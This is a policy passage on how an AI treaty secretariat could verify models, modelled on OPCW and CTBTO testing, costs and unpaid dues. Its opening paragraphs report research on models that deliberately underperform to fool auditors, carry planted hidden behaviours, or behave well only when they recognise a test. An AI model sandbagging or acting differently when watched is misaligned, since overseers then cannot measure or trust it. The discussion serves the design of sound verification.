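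The UK institute set a harder task in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor and colleagues. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which. Questioning the models did not work, because the dishonest ones imitated a weaker model well. A little further training on one correct worked example of the task brought out their full ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too. A proficiency test should therefore score whether evaluators measure a model's ability correctly, not whether they can tell if the model was hiding it.

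Test models are becoming easier to obtain. AuditBench (2026) contains 56 models with 14 kinds of planted hidden behaviour. A published collection is useful for training but soon becomes useless for blind testing, because participants learn what to look for. The OPCW has a milder version of this problem. *A review of spiking chemicals* (Johnson and Norman, 2017) identified the chemicals that organisers used more than once in the first 40 tests, and a laboratory could prepare for these. AI organisers would need to hide the ability in a new way for each test.

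A more basic weakness is that an ability organisers plant in a model over a few days may be easier or harder to find than one that emerged during months of ordinary training. The OPCW avoids this problem because the chemical it adds to a soil sample is the same substance a weapon would leave behind. A team that does well on a test with planted abilities has shown it is competent and honest about its evidence, but it might still miss a real ability.

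### Differences between a chemical and a model

A model is easier to share between laboratories than a soil sample, because copies of the file are identical and do not decay in transit, and two laboratories can prove they received the same file by comparing a short digital fingerprint. The model's measured ability is much less stable, because prompts, tools and other ways of drawing out its abilities keep improving after the test. A treaty would have to define an ability by the effort needed to bring it out, such as a fixed number of staff days and amount of compute.

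The rule for resolving disagreements should also be different for AI. In chemistry, two laboratories have to agree before the OPCW relies on a finding. For a model, one repeatable demonstration is enough, so a team that gets a model to break into a test network has shown that it can, even if another team fails. A second laboratory is then useful mainly for catching what the first one missed, which it can do only if the two miss different things.

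Two laboratories testing the same AI model are unlikely to make independent errors if the model can recognise tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined whether models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would deceive both laboratories, and the correlation between their errors would approach 1. Laboratories using different kinds of tests would be better protected than those using the same public tasks.

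Companies will also object to sending their models out, because every laboratory that holds the weights adds to the risk of theft. If each laboratory had a 1% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 2% with two laboratories and about 25% with 29. Bringing the testers to the model would be safer. The secretariat could run a secure building with machines cut off from the internet, where teams from two countries work separately on the same copy and take out only their results. The teams would still need to be able to retrain the model, which some developers will resist more than letting them question it.

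This would shift costs from governments to the secretariat. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, running 200 chips for 15 days would cost between $144,000 and $216,000. Two teams each testing 50 models a year would use computing worth about $14 million to $22 million, compared with the few hundred thousand euros the OPCW puts into its laboratory fund.

Few countries could supply the teams. After nearly 30 years of testing, only 24 of the OPCW's 193 member states have a designated environmental laboratory, even though the OPCW offers newcomers an easier entry test and staff exchanges with experienced laboratories. If AI testing followed a rule like the test-ban treaty's, which excludes both sides' nationals, only a handful of institutes could settle a dispute between the United States and China, and most of them are in countries allied with the United States. The OPCW opens designation to any laboratory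 in a member state that passes its test, which is how two Chinese laboratories, two Russian ones and an Iranian one joined the list. An AI network that admitted testers by blind test would give China a reason to take part that a network of like-minded institutes does not.

Work on such a test would have to start well before the treaty needed it. The OPCW began exercises on biological toxins in 2016. By 2024 it had held seven exercises and one trial test, and in March 2026 it was still reporting on a second trial, for ricin (OPCW, 2026).

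## What the nuclear-test monitoring network has cost to build and run

The laboratories that check air filters for the CTBTO are a small part of a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which the test-ban treaty's signatories have paid for since 1997. The network's accounts are the best cost record of a technical monitoring system built for a treaty. An AI secretariat would need a similar system, because inspectors can't watch every data centre all the time. The accounts show how such costs divide and change over the years better than they show the price of any one device.

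### The network

The International Monitoring System has 337 planned facilities in 89 countries, and more than 90% are already running (CTBTO, 2026). Seismic stations record shock waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record sound too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations filter the air for radioactive particles, and 40 of them will also detect radioactive gases. The table uses figures from CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Certified facilities meet the CTBTO's technical standards.

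| Facility | Planned | Certified by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 120 | 110 |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | 54 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | 11 |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | 73 |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 16 | 14 |
| Total | 337 | 307 |

The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which analyses them and sends both the data and its analyses to the signatories. The treaty leaves it to states, not the centre, to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. The network detected all six tests that North Korea announced. It located the first, in 2006, to within an area of 880 square kilometres, and the sixth, in 2017, to within 109, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). The 2017 estimate was more precise partly because more stations were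 working and partly because the explosion was much larger.

### What it cost to build

Between 1997 and 2025 the CTBTO's budgets totalled about $3.15 billion, and about 80% of that went to verification. Installing and upgrading stations took $558 million of the total, or about $1.7 million for each of the 321 planned stations. This average understates the full cost because the network took over some stations that states had already built. The CTBTO (2015) put its members' investment in the system at over $1 billion, which probably includes the data centre and some running costs.

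Costs vary widely by type of station. In 1997 the signatories set aside $6 million to acquire and install seismic stations. Their experts planned to spend the year's money on 18 of these and one hydroacoustic station, according to CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997). That is roughly $0.3 million per station, although some of the work was to upgrade existing stations.

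The hydroacoustic station at Robinson Crusoe Island, 670 kilometres off the coast of Chile, is at the other extreme. A tsunami destroyed it in 2010, and rebuilding it took four years and over $20 million, according to CTBTO's *Welcome back HA03*. Even after inflation, that is about 40 times the planned price of a seismic station. The station's underwater microphones hang at the depth where sound travels furthest, and a cable over 30 kilometres long connects them to the shore. Five of the 11 hydroacoustic stations avoid this expense by using seismometers on steep coasts, which record the ocean's sound after it has passed into the rock. These are far cheaper to install and maintain, but they lose some of the signal and locate its source less accurately, according to *The Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT International Monitoring System* (2022).

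Remote stations also take a long time to complete. The station at the Crozet Islands, in the southern Indian Ocean, was certified in 2017 after nearly 20 years of difficulties (CTBTO (2017)). The islands can be reached only by ship, and the nearest port is nearly 3,000 kilometres away, according to *Installation of IMS Hydroacoustic Station HA04 Crozet* (2017). Half of the station at Diego Garcia, also in the Indian Ocean, stopped working years ago, and the CTBTO scheduled its cable repair for 2026. An AI secretariat would avoid most of these costs, since large data centres already need roads, power lines and technicians to operate.

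### How running costs overtook construction

The CTBTO's experts forecast in May 1997 that the rest of the system would cost $130 million to $140 million to build. They expected the finished system to cost $50 million a year to run, plus $30 million to $40 million for verification staff. On those figures, two years of operation would cost more than the remaining construction.

The construction forecast was much too low. It covered the stations, data centre and communications, but the stations alone have since cost $558 million. Inflation explains part of the difference, as US prices roughly doubled between 1997 and 2025. Much of the rest is probably spending on replacements, because the $558 million includes upgrades and the forecast covered only the first installation.

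The forecast of annual costs has held up better. In 2025 prices it is about $160 million to $180 million a year. The CTBTO's official 2025 budget was $139.3 million, but that figure counts one euro as one dollar. At the July 2025 exchange rate the budget was worth about $149 million, of which 80%, or about $120 million, was for verification. Members are therefore running a nearly complete network on two thirds to three quarters of what the experts thought it would need. The experts may have overestimated the cost, but the state of the equipment suggests that members are also underpaying.

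In 2025 the CTBTO certified one new station and worked on 62 projects to replace or renovate equipment at existing ones, finishing 13 of them. At that pace, it would take about 25 years to renovate all 293 certified stations and 26 certified gas detectors once. It also made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had stopped working properly or were about to.

*Sustainment of the International Monitoring System* (Pérez Campos, 2025) describes the backlog as technical debt. Pérez Campos, who directs the CTBTO's monitoring division, also presented a 20-year replacement plan with a colleague. The plan estimates the cost of replacing each part from its expected lifespan. *The development of a long term strategy* (Perez Campos and Grobbelaar, 2025), which gives their own views and not the CTBTO's, reports a "critical funding gap". Spare parts are running out, some suppliers may disappear, and stations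 of the same age may fail together. The paper advises against running equipment until it breaks, since a station could then send no data for a long time.

The suggested fallback is to rely more on national monitoring and voluntary help. Replacement already depends partly on surplus money. The CTBTO had a cash surplus of $26.1 million from 2022 and 2023, and members gave up their claim to $12.4 million of it, including $9.9 million for station upkeep. Members also froze the budget for 2026 and 2027 in cash terms. The EU supports more discussion of how to pay for the network, according to the EEAS, its diplomatic service.

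### Where the money and staff go

The CTBTO spent about $158 million in 2025, including money from the surplus. Of this, $23.5 million (15%) came from the fund for installing and upgrading stations, and $11.9 million (8%) came from multi-year funds. The remaining $122.5 million came from the general fund and paid for salaries, station contracts, communications and everything else.

Staff probably account for a little under half of the general fund. The CTBTO had 325 employees on fixed-term contracts at the end of 2025, 221 of them professionals. If a professional costs $200,000 a year with pension and allowances, and a support employee half that, staff cost about $55 million a year.

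The data centre employs 103 people, more than any other division. The monitoring division, which looks after the stations, has 78, and the division that prepares for on-site inspections has 33. Another 107 work in administration, law, external relations and the executive offices. The data centre needs nearly twice as many professionals as the monitoring division, mainly because people outside the monitoring division operate the stations. Contractors do much of the remaining work, and the CTBTO committed $96 million to purchases and contracts in 2025.

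### What host states provide

Each station is on a state's territory and is usually run by local operators. In Australia, a national radiation agency runs the radionuclide stations. The one on Macquarie Island, in the sub-Antarctic, could not operate without the Australian research base there, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *CTBTO inspects Macquarie Island monitoring site*. The CTBTO's accounts do not include the cost of such bases.

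Host states bear even more of the cost of the auxiliary seismic stations, which make up more than a third of the network and supply data that the data centre uses to refine its findings. The hosts must pay to run, maintain and guard these stations. The CTBTO's regular budget covers only sending the data to Vienna and authenticating them, or proving that nobody has altered them. In 2024 the auxiliary stations delivered 84.1% of the data they should have, compared with 87.8% for the primary ones, so host funding works nearly as well on average. But some poorer countries can't afford it, and the EU, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped to pay for stations there.

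The CTBTO also needs host states to let equipment through customs without tax. Formal agreements grant this exemption, but only 50 of the 89 host states had signed one by the end of 2025, and 42 of those were in force. An AI treaty could avoid the problem by including customs and tax exemptions for monitoring devices in the treaty itself, instead of leaving them to dozens of separate negotiations.

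### Thirty years as a preparatory commission

All this spending has taken place before the treaty has entered into force. The CTBTO is formally a preparatory commission. The signatories created it by resolution in November 1996, two months after the treaty opened for signature. According to VCDNP (2024), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, they thought the verification system had to be ready on the day the treaty took effect. The secretariat started work in March 1997.

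The treaty will take effect 180 days after the last of 44 named states ratifies it. Of the nine whose ratification is still missing, the United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed the treaty, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have not. All 187 signatories are members of the commission and owe it assessed contributions, whether or not they have ratified.

The United States has paid for decades towards the nuclear test ban treaty, which its Senate rejected in 1999. In 2016 it was the largest payer, contributing about $32 million a year, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2016). It also hosts more of the monitoring network's facilities than any other country. China and Russia owe dues too because they have signed the treaty, and both host stations. Canada has ratified the treaty, and the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* describes its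 payment as a legally binding obligation of membership.

This is encouraging for an AI treaty, because the United States could help to pay for a secretariat without the two-thirds Senate vote needed for ratification. But a government willing to pay for a seismic station in Alaska might still refuse a monitoring device in an American company's data centre, because the station reveals little about American secrets and the device might reveal a lot.

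Provisional status has several costs:

- The CTBTO keeps about 240 trained inspectors on its roster, none of whom can yet carry out a real inspection.
- Its governing bodies aim to decide by consensus, so a single signatory can delay the replacement of equipment.
- The stations wear out while they wait, and the oldest have already needed new equipment.
- States that haven't ratified receive the data without accepting inspections, which may weaken their reasons to ratify.
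- National parliaments can attack parts of the budget. In 2017 the US House of Representatives adopted an amendment to stop American funding for everything except the monitoring stations. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, objected that the stations need the data centre to process what they record.

A more dangerous version of that amendment could appear in AI monitoring. A parliament might fund devices made by its country's companies while cutting the budget for the analysts who find violations in the data.

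The network has detected North Korea's nuclear tests. It also supplies more than 20 states with data for tsunami warnings, and scientists use its data to study the atmosphere and oceans. These uses give members a reason to keep paying for a treaty that isn't in force. An AI monitoring network would have fewer such uses, because its records would be too confidential to share with scientists.

### Other ways to start before a treaty takes effect

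The OPCW's preparatory commission, which worked in The Hague from 1993, had an easier job because the chemical weapons treaty needed ratification by any 65 states instead of a list of named ones. Hungary became the 65th on 31 October 1996, which set entry into force for 180 days later, on 29 April 1997. The commission had already planned the courses and used those 180 days to train the first inspectors, who began work in summer 1997.

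Hiring inspectors only after a fixed number of ratifications avoids paying them for years with nothing to inspect. But 180 days is less time than the IAEA usually takes to fill one vacancy, so an AI commission would have to choose its candidates beforehand and sign contracts once the last required ratification arrived. It would need its core of expert engineers much earlier, because they would design the checks that the inspectors learn.

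Other recent treaties have used an existing office as a temporary secretariat. The UN Environment Programme filled this role for the Minamata Convention on mercury, which states adopted in 2013 and which took effect in 2017. The UN's office for ocean law is doing so for the agreement on the high seas, in force since January 2026, until the new secretariat is ready. This is quick and cheap, but these offices mainly organise meetings and prepare documents. Such an office could run the negotiations over an AI secretariat's rules and budget, but its staff would not know how to design a device that detects a hidden training run.

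An AI commission could therefore combine the two models by borrowing an office for meetings and employing a small technical team from the start. It should be more cautious than the CTBTO about buying equipment early. Seismometers installed in 2002 were still useful two decades later, but monitoring devices bought for one generation of chips might be obsolete before the treaty took effect. Until ratification looks close, the money would be better spent on designs, trials, communications and training.

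### What an AI network would have to pay for

The CTBTO's main kinds of spending would all reappear in AI monitoring, in different proportions.

- **Devices.** These might be power meters, sensors on network cables, or security functions inside the chips. Each should cost far less than a station on a remote island, but there would be many more of them, and different manufacturers' chips might need different designs.
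- **Secure links.** The CTBTO pays to authenticate data even from stations it doesn't run, and an AI secretariat should do the same, because whoever controls the link could alter the evidence. The CTBTO moves only about 36 gigabytes a day from the whole world. AI monitors could stay near that volume if they sent summaries, though inspectors would then have to trust the device that wrote them.
- **A data centre.** Signatories can check the CTBTO's analysis because they receive the raw data. Companies would not allow this for logs of their computing work, so the AI secretariat would have to reach more of the conclusions itself and would need more analysts.
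- **Site visits.** The CTBTO can usually leave maintenance to the host's operators. A company's own technicians could not be the only people looking after the device that monitors their employer.
- **Replacement.** If a device lasts *L* years, the secretariat must replace 1/*L* of the stock every year. That is 4% a year for equipment that lasts 25 years and 20% for equipment that lasts five, which is a plausible working life for an AI chip. After *L* years, replacement has cost as much as the original purchase, before counting any running costs.

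A secretariat whose devices lasted five years could lose coverage during its second or third budget without money to replace them. That would be much sooner than for the CTBTO, whose network ran for roughly two decades before its shortage of replacement money became acute.

### Why seismic stations are a poor price guide

The CTBTO's costs are for a technology that changes slowly. Kazakhstan's station at Borovoye was certified in 2002 and did not need a major modernisation, funded by Kazakhstan, Germany and the CTBTO, until 2025, according to the National Nuclear Center of Kazakhstan's *AS057-Borovoye Seismic Station Upgrade* (2025). Nvidia, by contrast, now releases a new generation of AI chips about every year.

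A state cannot change how the Earth carries seismic waves. It could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but it would have to dig the cavity in secret and could not interfere with the stations in other countries. North Korea has never signed the treaty or hosted a station, but the network detected its tests. An AI monitor, by contrast, has to be installed inside the building it watches, on equipment that the monitored party owns and regularly replaces.

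Missing data would also matter more in a data centre than in the nuclear-test network. The primary seismic stations failed to deliver about 12% of their data in 2024, but the signal from an explosion reaches many stations, so others usually cover the gap. If the only monitor in a data centre sent no data for 12% of the year, the operator would have 44 unobserved days, which is enough for a large training run. An AI network would need duplicate devices and a rule that an unexplained gap triggers an inspection, and both would add to its costs.

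The CTBTO's engineers mostly deal with aging equipment, weather and remote locations. An AI secretariat would also have to pay skilled people to attack its own devices, then redesign and replace them whenever an attack worked. The CTBTO's accounts include no cost figure for that kind of work.

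## Budget freezes and unpaid dues at verification bodies

The CTBTO's members openly agreed to freeze its budget while its stations were wearing out. A verification body can also run short of cash when members approve a budget but some don't pay their share. This happened to the IAEA, the OPCW and the UN in 2026.

### Frozen budgets

The freezes go back to the Geneva Group, an alliance of large Western contributors that has tried to restrain spending by international organisations since the 1960s. John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to two IAEA directors-general, and John Carlson trace its policy in an essay in The Korea Times. In the 1980s the group began to insist on zero real growth, under which a budget rises only with inflation. It later moved to zero nominal growth, under which the cash amount does not rise at all. At 2.5% inflation, ten years of zero nominal growth cut a body's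 purchasing power by 22%.

The OPCW went through about a decade of budget freezes. In 2021 its then director-general, Fernando Arias, told members that it could not maintain its programmes on a budget that ignored inflation, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. Members then applied zero real growth to a limited degree for 2022 and 2023, approving the budget by 102 votes to 12. The IAEA is back on zero nominal growth in 2026.

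The largest contributors reasonably argue that secretariats rarely propose closing their own programmes, and that a fixed total forces them to choose between them. The IAEA did find savings in 2026, including in staff benefits. But an inspectorate doesn't decide how many sites it must inspect, and a freeze doesn't adjust the budget for that number.

Even zero real growth, the milder policy, would be inadequate for an AI treaty. If the number of covered sites grew by 20% a year, ten years of zero real growth would leave the secretariat with 16% of its original funding per site. Zero nominal growth would leave it with only slightly less, 13%. The treaty would need a budget formula tied to the number of sites or chips it covers.

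### Gifts in place of dues

Governments that hold the regular budget down often pay separately for the programmes they consider vital. The United States has long done this at the IAEA, and China now contributes significant sums too. In 2022, contributions through the US support programme equalled nearly a fifth of the regular safeguards budget.

The comparison for the whole agency depends on the size of its regular budget, which published accounts describe inconsistently. Tilemann and Carlson write that the United States and China account for 45% of the annual budget, "roughly $250 million". The newspaper's summary gives $250 million as the whole budget, but the EU's figures rule that out. The EU told the IAEA's budget committee in May that €124.2 million in unpaid dues was nearly a third of the 2025 assessment (EEAS, *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, 2026). If "nearly a third" means between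 30% and 33%, the assessment was roughly €373 million to €414 million, or about $410 million to $455 million.

The $250 million must therefore be the two countries' share, but it looks too high even for that, since 45% of the budget is between $184 million and $204 million.

If the United States pays about 25 of the 45 percentage points, its dues are around $100 million to $115 million a year. A US government funding schedule, OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, lists a separate $95 million in voluntary funding for the IAEA. The planned voluntary payments are therefore nearly as large as the dues.

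Gifts also bring costs that donors may not cover. The IAEA charges donors an overhead for administration, and in May the EU asked it to match what it spends from that charge to what it collects. This suggests that the regular budget, or a reserve, has been covering part of the cost of administering donors' projects.

### The IAEA's warning in June

The IAEA's auditor approved its 2025 accounts, and the agency had spent 99.8% of its regular budget. Such accounts count unpaid dues as money the agency will receive, so they can look healthy even when it is short of cash for salaries. The EU called the rise in unpaid contributions unprecedented.

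In June the IAEA's director-general, Rafael Grossi, told its Board of Governors that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of its members had not yet paid their dues, including some of those assessed the largest amounts, according to EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The agency would have needed about €140 million to €155 million more to run normally from mid-August to the end of the year.

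The agency did not shut down in mid-August. On 9 September, Tilemann and Carlson described both the crisis and the inspections as continuing, and in mid-November the agency was still preparing to hire its donor-funded AI engineer. Some of the overdue money probably arrived, since warnings like Grossi's usually count only the cash in hand and the payments a body can rely on. The warning was not necessarily empty, though. Tilemann and Carlson point out that uncertainty is itself disruptive, because the agency has to reschedule or cancel work before it knows whether the money will come.

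### The OPCW in November

The OPCW came closer to stopping work. In October it had received less than 65% of the year's dues, according to Life.ru's *ОЗХО приостановит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов на €20 млн* (2026). On 23 November its new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told the annual conference that about €20 million was still missing, roughly a quarter of the €83 million budget. The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reported that the OPCW had already spent its €8 million reserve.

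The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) ordered every division to pause operational activities from 1 December and review its plans for 2027 (TASS, 2026). Planned operations would also stop from 1 January if the unpaid dues did not arrive very soon, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026).

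The reserve covered €8 million of the €20 million gap. The remaining €12 million was about seven and a half weeks of spending at the OPCW's average budgeted rate of about €1.6 million a week. At that rate, the money would have run out around 7 November. The OPCW was still operating on 23 November, so it must have been spending more slowly than planned or putting off bills.

A pause in December can't close such a gap. December's entire budget is about €6.9 million, and a pause saves money on travel and equipment but not on salaries. The OPCW would still need some of the missing dues, or permission to carry debts into 2027.

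Most of the shortfall came from the United States. Gregory Koblentz, an American expert on chemical and biological weapons, told Reuters that by October it had paid only 20% of its €17 million in dues. If it had paid nothing more by 23 November, it owed €13.6 million of the €20 million shortfall, and all the other members together owed €6.4 million. The reserve was designed for ordinary late payments and would have covered the €6.4 million, but not a default by the largest payer as well.

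Germany gave the OPCW €1.4 million and Spain €350,000 in November, but both gifts went to trust funds reserved for particular purposes, such as the Syrian missions and training, according to Sada El-Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026). Britain, the largest voluntary contributor for 2024 to 2026, announced another £350,000 for Syria in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

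The pause includes deployments to Syria, where inspectors have found undeclared chemical weapons since the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Voluntary contributions pay for part of that work, but it also needs staff, security and transport from the regular budget. Voluntary contributions are therefore least useful when members don't pay their dues, because they fund additional work that depends on the organisation already running.

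The OPCW's Executive Council unanimously supported the revised budget for 2027, which restores the number of industrial inspections to 241 a year. The inspectors still might not have the money to carry them out.

The CTBTO has not reported a cash crisis on this scale, but in August the EU warned that funding problems threatened the organization's monitoring, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026). The CTBTO's visible problem is still the slower one of a frozen budget and aging stations.

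### The UN's refund rule

The UN's cash crisis matters to an AI secretariat because most treaty bodies have copied parts of the UN's financial rules. Members owed a record $1.57 billion to the regular budget at the end of 2025, and the UN began 2026 with no cash reserves. By the end of April, unpaid dues had risen to about $2.8 billion because the 2026 bills had gone out, according to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026). The approved regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion.

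An old rule made the shortage worse. The UN had to credit any unspent part of its budget against members' future bills, including money that members had never paid. Members in arrears received credits too (United Nations' *Amid Record UN Cash-Flow Challenges, Budget Committee Begins Resumed Session* (2026)).

A simplified example shows how this compounds. Suppose the budget is $100 and a member with a 20% share never pays.

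1. In the first year the UN collects $80 and spends it. The rule treats the missing $20 as unspent.
2. In the second year the UN subtracts $20 in credits and bills members for only $80. The same member pays nothing, so the UN collects $64.
3. Now $36 counts as unspent. In the third year the UN bills $64 and collects about $51.

The approved budget is $100 throughout, and every other member has paid its bill in full.

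In March the General Assembly's budget committee put off a decision on the rule (United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026)). China's delegate had argued that suspending refunds would not solve the underlying problem, which he said was the largest contributor's arrears. On 30 June the Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, so the UN will return unspent money only if it has the cash. In the example, the UN would collect $80 every year.

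The UN controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said that the old budget rule would have cost the regular budget $420 million in January 2027, about an eighth of this year's total. It would also have taken $225 million from peacekeeping in July 2026 and $900 million a year later. But he didn't consider the change a fix, and said the UN had no cash for its regular budget beyond August (Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026)).

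The UN got through September, when world leaders met in New York. In August the US government told Congress that it planned to pay $850 million, including $725 million for the regular budget (Amiri and Lee, 2026, *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes*). The $725 million is nearly one year of American regular dues. In October India still called the level of unpaid dues unacceptably high and peacekeeping finances more worrying (The New Indian Express, 2026, *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026*).

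An AI treaty could avoid this rule by letting the secretariat keep any real surplus until its reserve is full. Small sums can cause the same dispute, as happened between the OPCW and Russia.

### Late, unable or unwilling

Many states pay late without any dispute. By 25 March 2026, only 95 of the UN's 193 members had paid their regular dues for the year in full, and by early July 119 had. China eventually pays most of its dues, but late in the year. In July it still owed about $430 million of its bill of about $635 million, according to The Hitavada's *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026).

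Some dues arrive late because the payer and the verification body have different financial years. The OPCW's begins in January and the American one in October, which has at times put the United States behind on its payments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*. Late payment forced the OPCW to take €2.5 million from its reserve in September 2019 (OPCW (2019)). A bank might lend against a payment that always arrives in November, but no bank would lend against one that may never come, so the cause of a delay matters to the secretariat.

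Some states can't pay their dues, usually because of war or economic collapse, but the missing money has almost no effect on a verification body's cash, so a treaty can afford to be generous to them. The minimum share on the UN scale is 0.001%. At that rate, a state would owe the OPCW about €830 a year, and a hundred such states would together owe €83,000, which the OPCW spends in about nine hours.

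Deliberate withholding is damaging and can target a single function. In late 2018, members of the OPCW proposed putting the surplus from the 2016 budget into a special fund for identifying those responsible for chemical attacks, a new power that Russia opposed. Russia refused to contribute, demanded its share of the surplus back and threatened to deduct the same sum from its 2019 dues if it didn't get it, according to Topky.sk's *Rusko hrozí, že nezaplatí celý príspevok do rozpočtu OPCW na rok 2019*. A government that disliked model testing could similarly withhold money for an AI secretariat's testing division while paying for everything else.

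Members can also try to weaken a function without withholding dues, by proposing cuts to its budget. In the UN's June 2026 budget talks, China, backed by Russia, tried to cut many human rights posts from peacekeeping missions, but other delegations saved most of them (Human Rights Watch, *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China*, 2026).

The American withholding is broader. The Trump administration paid the UN nothing in 2025 and has demanded sweeping reforms in exchange for its support. Its main stated reasons are:

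- the UN wastes money, and its peacekeeping should offer taxpayers real value, with savings that last longer than one budget (United Nations' *Resuming Session ‘Under Considerable Strain’ of Ongoing UN Liquidity Crisis* (2026))
- it has too many staff
- it takes ideological positions that the administration opposes
- it has failed to fulfil its potential to broker peace

Some Republicans in Congress also objected that the August payment plan did too little to keep American money from the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. A House spending bill would cut assessed funding for the UN by $1.8 billion and provide nothing for its regular budget, according to the floor debate on GovInfo.

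None of these complaints is about nuclear or chemical inspections, and the OPCW isn't a UN agency. On 20 October the think tank analyst Andrea Stricker wrote that two leading non-proliferation agencies faced limits on US funding, although the State Department had identified both as serving US national security (Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*). The OPCW's lost dues may therefore be a side effect of a quarrel with other organisations. An AI secretariat could also lose a fifth of its income this way, even if it did its work well and kept the support of the responsible ministry.

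Withholding dues may also have worked. The UN's regular budget for 2026 is 7% smaller than the previous year's, and the American delegate welcomed the reduction as progress. Other members had reasons to cut too, but a government whose demands are met after it stops paying has little reason to stop withholding.

### A sanction that comes too late

The usual penalty for unpaid dues is the loss of a vote. At the IAEA, a member more than two years in arrears can't vote in the governing bodies, and the UN and the OPCW have similar rules. All three allow exceptions for members that fall behind for reasons beyond their control.

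Tilemann and Carlson think the IAEA's rule that members with large arrears lose their vote has so far been enough to deter prolonged default, and they may be right. But the rule does not prevent members from paying a year late, and cash reserves run out much sooner than that. The OPCW's €8 million reserve covered five weeks of spending. The United States could owe the OPCW almost €34 million, more than four times that reserve, before losing its vote. At the IAEA, the United States and China could together owe nearly 90% of a year's budget and still vote.

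Losing its vote over unpaid dues is also a weaker penalty for a large contributor than it appears. Treaty bodies make many decisions by consensus, and a government that pays a quarter of the budget and hosts many of the inspected facilities will be consulted whether or not it can vote. The United States kept its vote in the General Assembly in 2026 while owing the UN about $5 billion. Losing that vote would not have affected its Security Council veto, which comes from a different article of the Charter.

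An AI treaty could penalize unpaid dues sooner and more severely. After six months of arrears, for example, a state might lose its right to request challenge inspections, its seat on the council or its access to confidential findings about rivals. Losing access to findings would probably matter most, because each large power would join mainly to learn what the other was doing. But a state that no longer received findings might also stop admitting inspectors, so the other members would have to decide whether collecting its dues justified that risk.

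### Reserves and deposits

A secretariat can calculate the reserve it needs from the default it wants to survive. The table is based on a budget of $300 million and unchanged spending. That budget is towards the upper end of what the IAEA's costs imply for a treaty covering large data centres.

| What happens | Reserve needed | Share of yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| A member with a 22% share pays six months late | $33 million | 11% |
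| The same member pays nothing for a year | $66 million | 22% |
| It pays nothing for two years | $132 million | 44% |
| Two members with 45% between them pay nothing for a year | $135 million | 45% |
| They pay nothing for two years | $270 million | 90% |

The OPCW's reserve was just under 10% of its budget, so it would have fallen slightly short even in the first case. An AI secretariat could build a 45% reserve by adding 5% to every bill for nine years, but it would be exposed to shortfalls for most of that time.

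A new body could ask each state to deposit one year's dues when it ratifies the treaty. If a state stopped paying, the body would draw on that state's deposit before using other members' money. This would double each state's first-year payment. Asking for the deposit is much easier at the start, when governments want the treaty, than after they have grown used to paying late.

Like any reserve, the deposit makes non-payment look harmless. The IAEA and the UN have both continued past the dates when they warned their money would run out, and finance ministries may conclude that they can ignore the next warning. The secretariat could reduce this danger by publishing the number of inspections cancelled because of each late payment, even when the reserve covers salaries.

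If governments had to pay their 2028 dues at the start of 2027, the secretariat would know a year ahead how much money it had and could cut its least important work instead of whatever was scheduled for December. Advance payment would not bring in more money from a government that refused to pay, but that government would have to reveal its intention a year before the effects appeared, giving the others time to respond. Legislatures that approve spending one year at a time, as the US Congress mostly does, might resist paying in advance.

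### Interest, caps and endowments

A verification body could charge interest on late dues. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, charges 3% a year on unpaid dues for the first six months and 6% after that. At those rates, a state that owed the OPCW €13.6 million for a whole year would owe another €612,000. That might persuade a finance ministry to pay in March instead of September, and it would roughly cover the cost of a bank loan. But interest won't work on a government that refuses to pay its dues, because it won't pay the interest either.

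A lower cap on any one member's share limits the damage from withholding. If the OPCW had capped shares at 10%, its reserve would nearly have covered a complete default by the United States. But a lower cap also raises the other members' dues. If two countries' shares fell from 20% each to 10%, the other members' combined share would rise from 60% of the budget to 80%, and each would pay a third more. The two countries paying less would be the ones with the most AI companies and the most sites to inspect.

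In 2000 the UN General Assembly lowered the cap on any one member's share of the regular budget from 25% to 22%, a change the US Congress had demanded before it would release overdue dues. An AI treaty should fix the cap in its text, so that a large contributor can't use its arrears to bargain for a lower one.

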